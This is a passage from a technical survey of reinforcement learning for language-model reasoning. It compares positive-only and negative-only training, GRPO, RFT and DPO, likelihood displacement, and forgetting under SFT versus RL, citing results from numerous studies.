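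Entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly in positive-only training, stayed close to the untrained model's level in negative-only training, and declined gradually under PPO and GRPO. The PPO and GRPO runs also had a small KL penalty that the other two lacked, so the comparison between positive-only and negative-only training is cleaner.

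Zhu and colleagues ran a second test on Qwen3-4B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers or skip it. With the reasoning mode off, negative-only training reached 94.0% on MATH and GRPO reached 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the model scores with the mode on and no further training. Positive-only training brought no improvement. The model already had the skill, and making its incorrect responses less likely was enough to bring it out.

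Performance fell noticeably after hundreds of updates of negative-only training. A version of REINFORCE that gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones avoided this decline. It also matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem and solved 96.7% with 256 attempts.

### When the model lacks the skill

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such results depend on how well the model can already do the task. They repeated the comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They also added SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, and KOR-Bench's Operation tasks, which give the model new rules to apply.

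| Model and task | Before | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

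On the logic puzzles, which neither model could do at first, negative-only training achieved nothing. When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, the softmax spreads that probability over all the other answers, right and wrong. If training removes a wrong answer that has 30% of the probability, and the other answers share that 30% in proportion to their own probabilities, a pass rate of 40% rises to 57%. A pass rate of 1% rises only to 1.4%, because most of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers.

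Test problems in the pretraining data could instead explain Qwen's results in mathematics. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Negative-only training also helped on the Operation tasks, where Wu and colleagues found no such signs of memorization, so they attribute the difference to skill.

Their experiment exaggerates the weakness of negative examples. The rewards were 1 and 0, so a wrong answer got a negative weight only because DAPO subtracts the group's average. With that baseline, dropping the successes on a hard prompt removes nearly all of the expected update (98% at a pass rate of 2%). Zhu and colleagues instead gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and used no baseline, which keeps the whole expected update but makes estimates of it very noisy when successes are rare. Some of the failure on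 SynLogic may therefore come from the weighting.

Prior skill also predicts the outcomes imperfectly. Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak in mathematics, yet it gained slightly more on MATH500 from wrong answers than from right ones. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested three more models. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either right or wrong answers alone, but improved more with both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was already good at mathematics and had learned long reasoning by SFT on a stronger model's answers. It got worse with either kind of answer alone and improved steadily only with both.

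Their third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess the final answer without reasoning when it was trained only on right answers. When it was trained only on wrong answers, its reward fluctuated and its text eventually broke down into garbled characters, because training kept moving probability away from likely tokens without specifying where it should go. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on right and wrong answers for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the ratio between them mattered more than their size, and giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best.

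### Which mistakes teach the most

Researchers were interested in wrong answers as training data before these experiments. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*, found that fine-tuning a model on more of its own correct solutions doubled the value of a set of synthetic problems, but could also reinforce irrelevant or wrong steps that had led to the right answer by luck. Adding wrong solutions had about the same effect as using eight times as many synthetic problems.

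The gain depended on locating the mistake. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time from one step but only 10% of the time from the next, the second step is probably the mistake. The method penalizes that step, which makes it a form of advantage-weighted RL with an advantage for every step. Lowering the probability of the whole solution would also penalize the valid steps before the mistake.

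Researchers have recently tried to find or create more instructive mistakes. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They gave a high reward for a wrong answer in the correct format and a bonus when a reward model or a language-model judge rated the reasoning highly. They then used these solutions as the rejected answers in DPO and the target model's own correct answers as the preferred ones. They started DPO from models that had already gone through RL.

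The convincing mistakes raised the three models' average scores across seven benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.6 points, while ordinary wrong answers lowered them by 0.6 to 4.4 points. One reason for the difference is that DPO's weighting leaves almost no gradient for a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The gains are small, however, and well below the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. A single model wrote all the convincing mistakes, so DPO may also have responded to that model's style.

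A wrong final answer often follows mostly sound reasoning. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate wrong answers rather than make them less likely. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on either the right or the wrong ones. Both models scored 53.5% in mathematics, but on tests of general reasoning the model trained on wrong solutions scored 66.2%, compared with 51.4% for the model trained on right ones.

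Many of those solutions may not have been wrong. When Tian and colleagues had a language model classify the errors, it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 rejected mathematics solutions to faults in the evaluation, such as an incorrect reference answer or a failure to read the model's answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that imitating mistakes is useful, and better evidence that a verifier's negative labels can be unreliable. A method that lowers the probability of wrongly rejected answers would be training against good reasoning.

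### Wrong answers in a likelihood loss

Negative examples do not require a policy gradient. Negative-aware fine-tuning, from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*, fits them with ordinary maximum likelihood. It starts from the observation that the policy which generated the answers, π_old, is a mixture. If p is its pass rate on a prompt, then

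π_old = p·π⁺ + (1−p)·π⁻,

where π⁺ is the distribution of its right answers and π⁻ that of its wrong ones. RFT trains the model to match π⁺. But any guess about π⁺ also implies a guess about π⁻:

π⁻ = (π_old − p·π⁺)/(1−p).

The method replaces π⁺ with π_θ, the policy being trained. It then maximizes log π_θ on correct answers and log π⁻ on incorrect ones, where π⁻ is the implicit negative policy. It needs no second network because π⁻ is a formula in π_θ and π_old.

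Let z = π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x). The gradient of the second term is

−[p·z/(1 − p·z)]·∇log π_θ(y|x),

so fitting the wrong answers lowers their likelihood. At the start, z is 1, right answers have weight 1, and wrong answers have weight −p/(1−p). For a pass rate of 10%, that is 1 and −0.11, the same ratio as GRPO's 3 and −0.33. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when every update uses fresh samples. In their experiments on mathematics with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, negative-aware fine-tuning clearly beat RFT and matched or exceeded GRPO and DAPO.

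On later updates, the weight shrinks as the wrong answer becomes less likely. With p = 0.5, it goes from −1 to −0.05 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before. If a wrong answer instead becomes more than 1/p times as likely as before, the implied probability turns negative, and the loss needs a lower limit on that probability to stay defined.

A supervised loss with a correct probability model of the failures can produce a negative gradient. Learning from bad answers therefore doesn't distinguish RL from supervised learning, though it does distinguish GRPO from RFT.

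### When the preferred answer also loses probability

If a policy has a separate logit for each answer, a DPO step always makes the preferred answer more likely. Likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability along with the rejected one, must therefore come from what different answers share inside the network.

Suppose a single internal number h determines a model's reply to a yes-or-no question. Raising h by 1 changes the logit of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. Annotators prefer "No" to "Never". If training can change only h, DPO will increase it, because this widens the margin between "No" and "Never".

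| Reply | Before | After h rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.71 |

"No" is now more likely relative to "Never", which matches the label, but the model usually answers "Yes". The two negative replies are similar, and the direction that separates them also points towards "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) analysed this mechanism in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They showed that displacement is worst when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly. In some cases, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply increased the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both answers in a pair were often refusals, so making one less likely also made the other less likely and harmful answers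 more likely. The problem shrank when they removed the pairs whose answers the model represented most similarly.

This complicates the search for instructive mistakes. A model learns more from a convincing wrong solution because it is close to a right one, but that closeness also causes displacement. Razin and colleagues measure closeness by comparing the model's internal representations, so two solutions can look alike to a reader and still be safe to contrast, but a reader cannot tell this from the text alone.

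Pushing down an answer that is already very unlikely causes a related problem, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) traces it to gradient ascent on the loss in the wrong conditions. The softmax step from the start of this section reproduces it. Suppose a policy gives its most likely token a probability of 70%, two others 20% and 9%, and the rejected token 1%. One step with η = 1 against the rejected token changes these to 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains ten percentage points, almost all of them from the other two tokens, because the rejected token had only one point to lose.

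In DPO, raising the probability of the preferred answer would cancel this effect if both answers were single tokens. Longer answers diverge after a few words, and from then on the increases and decreases apply in different contexts. Rejected answers that the policy did not generate contain many tokens to which it assigns low probability, so repeatedly lowering their probability concentrates the policy on the continuations that were already most likely. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why long DPO training can produce repetitive text. They propose first running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that DPO does not push down answers that are already improbable.

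Tang, Zhan and colleagues' experiments with token weights fit this account. Stronger penalties on likely tokens in wrong answers raised the policy's entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. They therefore propose giving extra weight early in training to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in right ones. A policy's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, so negative gradients are safer on-policy than on a fixed dataset.

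### Penalties on old samples

Even a sensible penalty becomes harmful if training applies it for too long. Take a fixed dataset from a policy μ, with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The REINFORCE update on these data maximizes

Σ_right μ(y)·log π(y) − Σ_wrong μ(y)·log π(y).

The second term has no upper limit, so training can always increase it by making a wrong answer less likely. In on-policy training, the wrong answer would soon stop appearing among the samples, but in a fixed dataset it remains, and each pass lowers its logits further and disturbs the parameters that other answers depend on.

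Le Roux and colleagues proposed tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) for this problem. It multiplies the penalty on a wrong answer by min(π(y)/μ(y), 1). If μ gave an answer 1% of the time and the policy now gives it 0.1% of the time, the penalty has a tenth of its original weight. Driving the answer's probability to zero then brings only a finite gain, so the objective has an upper limit. Right answers keep their full SFT weight however unlikely they have become, which lets training recover them if a penalty elsewhere has pushed their probability down. Negative-aware fine-tuning tapers its penalty in much the same way, since the weight on an answer is approximately −p·π_θ/π_old once that answer has become unlikely.

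Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, with 16 sampled solutions to each GSM8K training problem and one pass over the data. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed until most of its solutions lacked a final answer in the required form. PPO stopped improving early because its clipping removes the gradient from any answer whose probability has changed by more than a set amount. DPO did better than both, and TOPR did best. Training only on correct solutions was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR, mainly because it left more problems with few or no correct solutions.

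The untruncated ratio π/μ also tapers the penalty, and in the default setting it produced a model as accurate as TOPR's. When 60% of the data were wrong solutions and the researchers loosened the limit on gradient size, TOPR still improved the model, but the untruncated version left 31% of solutions unusable, compared with 12% before training.

Once wrong answers can be penalized safely, they can make up most of the data. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH peaked when correct answers had 10% to 20% of the total weight. Le Roux and colleagues therefore tried keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones. After several rounds on GSM8K, accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when correct solutions were still scarce.

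### How the two components change during training

Most of this evidence concerns single updates or training on one kind of answer. DPO and PPO make some answers more likely and others less likely at the same time, and the roles of these two effects could change during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured each effect separately. They took the final model's answers to held-out prompts and calculated, at each of the earlier checkpoints, whether a small step along the positive or the negative part of the gradient would make those answers more likely.

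In DPO on UltraFeedback, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers on prompts like those in the training data, and the negative part had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training and the negative part moved it away from them, but later the two switched. Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B both showed the late influence of the negative part, which suggests that rejected answers may help DPO generalize beyond its training prompts.

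In PPO, the positive part led towards the final answers throughout training, while the negative part led away from them and slightly outweighed the positive part. GRPO showed a similar pattern on a tool-use task. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative part as sustaining exploration, which is consistent with the high entropy in Zhu, Xia and colleagues' negative-only runs. But the measurement only concerns where training ended up, so a step away from the final answers could be exploration, useful restraint or interference.

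To find out which, they removed one component of DPO while it was pointing away from the final answers. Win rates fell when they removed the negative part early and when they removed the positive part late, so the opposing component was useful in both periods. They also tried a schedule that shifts weight from the positive to the negative part during DPO, and it beat standard DPO on the models they tested. The two results seem to conflict, because a schedule that starts with no negative weight repeats the early removal that lowered win rates, so how gradually the weights change probably matters.

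## Same data, different methods: reward and accuracy

To separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of learning from bad answers, an experiment should give every method the same prompts and scorer and change one thing at a time. No study has fully done this, but several come close.

### Fresh samples and negative gradients, apart and together

Tajwar and colleagues compared preference-training methods on tasks where they could control how likely good answers were at the start of training. The simplest task was a bandit problem, a one-step choice with a known reward, in which the policy wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The best tokens were rare under the reference model in one version and common in the other.

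They then trained language models to control the length of their answers, so they could measure the true reward exactly. One task rewarded the shortest possible answers, which the reference model seldom gave, and another rewarded answers of average length. None of the methods had access to this reward. Offline methods trained on comparisons, and online methods used a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. A third task also rewarded short answers, but they had cut 95% of the answers in its comparisons to a random short length, so the data looked little like the reference model's writing.

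The researchers varied the freshness of the samples by changing how many answers the policy generated at a time, while keeping each update at 64 answers. With larger batches, later updates used staler samples. Fresher samples generally helped PPO, RWR and REINFORCE when short answers were best, but made little difference when average-length answers were best. Negative gradients followed the same pattern. Offline DPO, which uses them, beat offline RWR and SFT on the preferred answers when good answers were unlikely, but the three were about equal when good answers were already common.

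The next table gives results for the three tasks where good answers were unlikely.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward | Length, short answers best | Length, skewed comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

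Online DPO or IPO, which has both properties, was best or tied for best on every task. It converged in 0.4 hours on each length task, while PPO took five to seven. PPO also has both properties, but it did no better than offline DPO on the two length tasks. The form of the loss evidently matters too. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a contrast between two answers gives a stronger and less noisy signal than PPO's update. PPO's ranking is uncertain, though, because its results on the length tasks varied widely (the length of 20.5 has a reported spread of 25.4).

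The experiments on real preference data tested the two properties separately. Fresher samples raised the reward of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with RWR or REINFORCE. Offline DPO beat SFT trained on the preferred answers for both Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The evidence that the two benefits add together comes from the bandit and length tasks.

Reusing a sample can partly replace drawing a new one. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because of its clipping. Best-of-n training improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more. Its likelihood loss has no clipping and keeps moving the policy back towards the older model that generated the samples.

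### Mode-seeking as an explanation

Tajwar and colleagues attribute both effects to the difference between mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives. They argue that fresh samples and negative gradients both make training mode-seeking, so it quickly moves probability onto a few good answers, while offline weighted likelihood spreads probability over all of them. Their argument is about speed and applies even if the model could match the target exactly.

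Let p be an answer's current probability and q its probability under the target π*. With a separate logit for each answer, one gradient step of size η changes the logit by

forward KL: η·(q − p)

reverse KL: η·p·[log(q/p) + KL(π‖π*)].

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the first step from the reference model gives these changes, in units of η:

| Answer | Current probability | Target probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
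|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.215 | −0.285 | −0.300 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.467 | +0.067 | +0.160 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.318 | +0.218 | +0.140 |

Reverse KL raises B's logit the most because B is already likely, while forward KL raises C's the most because C is furthest below its target.

This is hard to reconcile with the experiments, where the supposedly mode-seeking methods had their largest advantage when good answers were rare. The factor p slows reverse KL on exactly those answers. According to one part of the theorem, reverse KL separates two equally likely answers more strongly than forward KL, for suitable constants. If the targets are 60% and 20%, this holds when both answers start at 40% (a difference of 0.44 for reverse KL and 0.40 for forward KL), but fails when both start at 10% (0.11 and 0.40).

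The comparison also assumes that forward KL is minimized using samples from π*, which no offline method has. Offline methods reweight answers from the reference model, so their data contain few of the rare good ones. A simpler explanation is that fresh samples help because they contain more good answers as the policy improves.

The supporting lemmas need further assumptions. The proof that fresh-sample methods minimize a reverse KL assumes that weighted likelihood on fresh samples optimizes the KL-regularized objective, but repeated RWR drifts away from that objective unless the weights include a correction. The lemma on negative gradients shows that, for any model, a negative term widens the margin on some pairs at least as much as training without it would. The stronger result, that the preferred answer becomes more likely than it would without the negative term, requires that raising the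 probability of one answer in the pair does not, on average, raise the other's. Pairs of similar answers often violate this condition. In the paper's experiments, both answers lost probability when Pythia trained on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. The preferred answers gained probability when Mistral trained on UltraFeedback, where the two answers in a pair differed more.

### Training only on correct answers, with fresh samples

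A program can check each answer in mathematics, so no reward model complicates the comparison. In each iteration, Xiong and colleagues drew 1,024 problems from a pool of about 860,000 and sampled four new answers to each. They tuned every method and compared RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, with methods that also use wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

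| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ adds two parts of PPO to RAFT. It weights each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and it stops raising a token's probability once that change passes a limit. With both additions, RAFT++ scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT on Qwen and 0.2 points lower than GRPO. Using the weighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

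To find out why GRPO works, Xiong and colleagues modified REINFORCE step by step on the Llama model. They gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. Dropping the prompts on which all four answers were wrong brought the largest improvement. Training on such a prompt only lowers the probability of the four wrong answers, since there is no correct one to reinforce. Neither dropping prompts with only correct answers nor dividing by the standard deviation helped much. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from ignoring prompts with no correct answer.

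This explanation is less certain because another of their variants, which subtracts each prompt's average reward, removes the same prompts from training but did not improve the reward. The explanation also applies only to GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE. RAFT too skips prompts without a correct answer, so those prompts cannot explain GRPO's small lead over RAFT++.

The course of training better explains that lead. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy collapsed, and GRPO overtook it. On Llama, raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept the entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training. Training on wrong answers is thus one way to preserve variety, but changing the clipping can also preserve some of it.

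Samineni and colleagues also sampled from the current policy throughout training. They used about 7,500 problems from GSM8K and 8,000 from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with likelihood training on correct answers alone, and with a version that also lowers the likelihood of wrong answers, giving correct and wrong answers equal weight.

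| Model and task | GRPO | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 62.0% | 57.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.6% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 44.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 53.6% | 65.9% |
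| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 56.0% | 56.9% | 54.9% |

On GSM8K, training on correct answers alone trailed GRPO by 3 to 5 points for all four models, a small but consistent gap. Adding wrong answers closed most of it. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also came within about a point of GRPO when trained on both correct and wrong answers.

The Countdown results are more mixed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on correct answers alone fell 18 points short of GRPO, a gap that Samineni and colleagues describe as slight. Adding wrong answers to the training data recovered 12 of those points. For Qwen2.5-0.5B the order reversed, but the KL penalty explains much of that, since GRPO without the penalty scored 42.4%. Their claim that filtered SFT matches GRPO therefore holds best for the version that includes wrong answers, which is close to a policy gradient.

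### One draw from the base model

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares one-round RFT with GRPO on a synthetic counting task, using Qwen3-4B-Base. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers in several steps, then compute a result such as the sum or the median. For RFT, the base model wrote 192 answers to each training prompt and was then trained on the correct ones. GRPO made 300 updates, each on 64 new answers. Chaudhry searched over 27 training runs for the best RFT settings but used a single recipe for GRPO.

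The training prompts came in three sets: 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and 73 of the mixed prompts, chosen because the base model had solved them at least once but not every time in eight attempts. The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | One-round RFT | Three-round RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | – | 74.3% |
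| Mixed | 69.6% | – | 78.8% |
| Curated | 66.9% | 70.1% | 77.8% |

On the curated prompts, GRPO led one-round RFT by 10.9 points. Sampling from the improved model in two more rounds closed 3.2 points of that gap, or about 30%. That share is uncertain because the three-round version also made more updates and trained on more correct answers, and because evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by as much as 2.3 points.

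The curated comparison was planned in advance, but GRPO sampled 19,200 answers in it and RFT only 14,016. The extra answers probably do not explain GRPO's lead, because it still led by 8.4 points on the easy prompts and 9.2 points on the mixed prompts, where both methods sampled 19,200. Chaudhry added the easy and mixed comparisons and the three-round version after seeing the test results, so they are weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

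Chaudhry used the curated set to test whether GRPO wins by choosing better prompts. The prediction was that RFT would recover most of the gap if it trained only on prompts with mixed results, the ones GRPO can learn from. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower than when it trained on the full mixed set. Choosing prompts is therefore not enough, at least in this form, because it leaves the number of answers per prompt unbalanced. For example, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the mixed set came from the 34 hard prompts.

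This imbalance could matter a lot, because 76% of GRPO's gain on the curated prompts came from hard test problems. On those problems, the base model scored 29%, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and GRPO 53% after training on the curated prompts. On easy problems, every method scored between 92% and 97%. A cap on the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap, but the study did not include one.

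One round of RFT barely changed the base model's accuracy when the model gave its single most likely answer, so the experiment compares a GRPO recipe that worked with an RFT recipe that mostly did not. RFT did raise the average accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But that gain may also come from formatting, because a control run of GRPO that rewarded any completed answer in the right format, correct or not, reached 60.3% on the same measure.

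The other 70% of the gap comes from several differences. GRPO also learned from wrong answers, compared answers to the same prompt, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and drew more answers. The experiment can't separate their effects.

### RL after good demonstrations

GRPO's gain also depends on what the model has already learned. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark in which a model diagnoses faults in the settings and logs of AI training jobs. A program grades each part of the answer, so partly correct answers earn partial credit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 perfect answers written by the program that generated the tasks, then ran GRPO on the same training tasks.

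| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| SFT only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

SFT gained more than 50 points on each set. GRPO then added 0.22 points on hard tasks (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on unfamiliar forms (0.02 to 0.68). The researchers had singled out these task types in advance.

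Sagtani and Garg suggest that the errors left after SFT were too consistent to give GRPO the differences in reward it needs. The model tended to miss the same part of a task each time. After SFT, 160 of the 200 hard tasks still had imperfect scores, and on 95 of these the model's three test answers earned identical scores.

The run may also have been too small to show much effect from GRPO. GRPO without SFT gained only 1.6 and 3.0 points, although the untrained model had far more room to improve. Its 60 updates used 7,680 sampled answers in total, compared with 4,096 in each iteration of Xiong and colleagues' training. Sagtani and Garg limit their claim to this scale, one model and one training run. Perfect demonstrations also favour SFT. Many tasks have no such demonstrations, and RL needs only a way to check answers.

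### Why the results differ

How often new answers are drawn is the clearest difference between the studies in which filtered training nearly matches GRPO and the one in which it does not. RAFT drew new answers every few updates. On the curated prompts, Chaudhry's one-round RFT drew answers once for about 1,660 updates, and the three-round version drew them once per 650 or so, while GRPO drew new answers for every update. Three rounds are still much closer to one round than to GRPO in this respect, so the 30% they recovered does not show how much continuous resampling would recover. Chaudhry also says this and does not claim to contradict the earlier results.

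The number of prompts differs just as much. A model that trains for several passes on correct answers to 100 problems can memorize them, while a model that draws from 860,000 problems rarely sees the same problem twice. No study varied the number of prompts and the refresh rate separately, so either could explain the larger gap.

A model's skill before training explains some of the pattern. Chaudhry's methods produced different results on hard problems but nearly the same results on easy ones, as we would expect from Tajwar and colleagues' results. But all three models in the Countdown table started with scores near zero, and training only on correct answers worked well for two of them and badly for the third. A low starting score can mean that a model lacks the skill or that it answers in the wrong format, and the choice of method may matter more in one case than in the other.

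Tuning can make a method look better or worse than it is. The gain from RAFT to RAFT++ was larger than the difference between RAFT++ and GRPO. In Chaudhry's study, the search over learning rates and epochs favoured RFT, which makes GRPO's lead more convincing, but such a search can't correct for an unbalanced dataset or a single draw.

### An experiment that would separate the factors

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, could measure each one. Its core would have four versions of training:

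| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One draw from the starting model | One-round RFT | Likelihood training with a limited penalty on wrong answers |
| New answers for every update | RAFT | GRPO or REINFORCE with a baseline |

Chaudhry compared the top left version with the bottom right one. Xiong et al. and Samineni et al. compared the two in the bottom row. If fresh samples matter most, RAFT should close most of Chaudhry's gap. If wrong answers matter most, the top right version should. If the two benefits add up, as they did on the length tasks, each version should close part of the gap.

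All four versions would need the same number of sampled answers, the same number of updates and the same tuning budget. They should also give each prompt the same total weight, or the balance between easy and hard prompts would change with the method. Running all four with 100 prompts and again with 10,000 would test the effect of the number of prompts. To test the effect of prior skill, some runs could start from the base model and others from a model trained on demonstrations, and results could be reported separately for easy and hard problems.

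Three runs of each version would be too few to learn how the factors interact. If repeated runs vary by 1.7 points, as GRPO's did on the curated prompts, three runs of each version would usually reveal a 3-point benefit from fresh samples or from wrong answers. Detecting that one benefit is 3 points larger when the other is present would take about ten runs of each version, or 40 runs for each combination of starting model and number of prompts. Chaudhry's roughly 50 runs took 253 GPU-hours, so each set of 40 at that scale would take about 200 GPU-hours, not counting tuning.

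## Which factor protects earlier abilities

A model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update meant for chemistry questions can also change how it writes code. Researchers call a large loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. They measure it by testing the model on tasks outside the training data, both before and after training.

Two models with the same accuracy on a new task can forget different amounts because most tasks have many solutions. In the three-answer example where B and C pass, a policy that gives B 80% of the time and C 20% is always right, as is one that always gives C. The first policy has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the reference model, and the second has 2.30. If changes on one prompt also affect answers to others, the second policy will probably forget more.

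### Forgetting at equal accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO on four new tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can. GRPO used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. In mathematics and chemistry, SFT used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

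A training method can cause less forgetting simply because it teaches the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted, for each method, the best earlier-task score at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, earlier-task scores stayed nearly level with GRPO but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a substantial drop in earlier-task scores. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

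A model's benchmark score can drop just because it now answers in the wrong format. To check for deeper changes, the researchers compared each model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the base model's. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as the base model, the RL model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

### KL divergence as a predictor

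To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to run hundreds of times. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. They pretrained the network on this task and on recognizing clothes, fine-tuned it on the digit task alone, and measured how much of its ability to recognize clothes it lost.

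The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and the average is over π₀'s answers to new-task prompts. A quadratic fit in this KL had an R² of 0.96. The KL in the other direction reached 0.93, while measures of change in the weights or activations reached at most 0.58. For the language models, the fit with KL(π₀‖π) was weaker, with an R² of 0.71.

SFT on digits used two arbitrary sets of labels. The first labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and the second labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random and each odd digit 1 or 5. If the pretrained network spreads its probability evenly over the five correct digits, fitting the first set requires a KL(π‖π₀) of ln 5, or 1.61, and fitting the second requires ln 2.5, or 0.92. The two sets produced different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but the same relation between KL and forgetting.

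### Fresh samples or negative examples

Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of on-policy sampling and negative gradients by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

| | Without negative gradients | With negative gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Offline answers | SFT: substantial forgetting | SimPO: similar to SFT |
| On-policy answers | REINFORCE with reward 1 or 0: similar to GRPO | GRPO: little forgetting |

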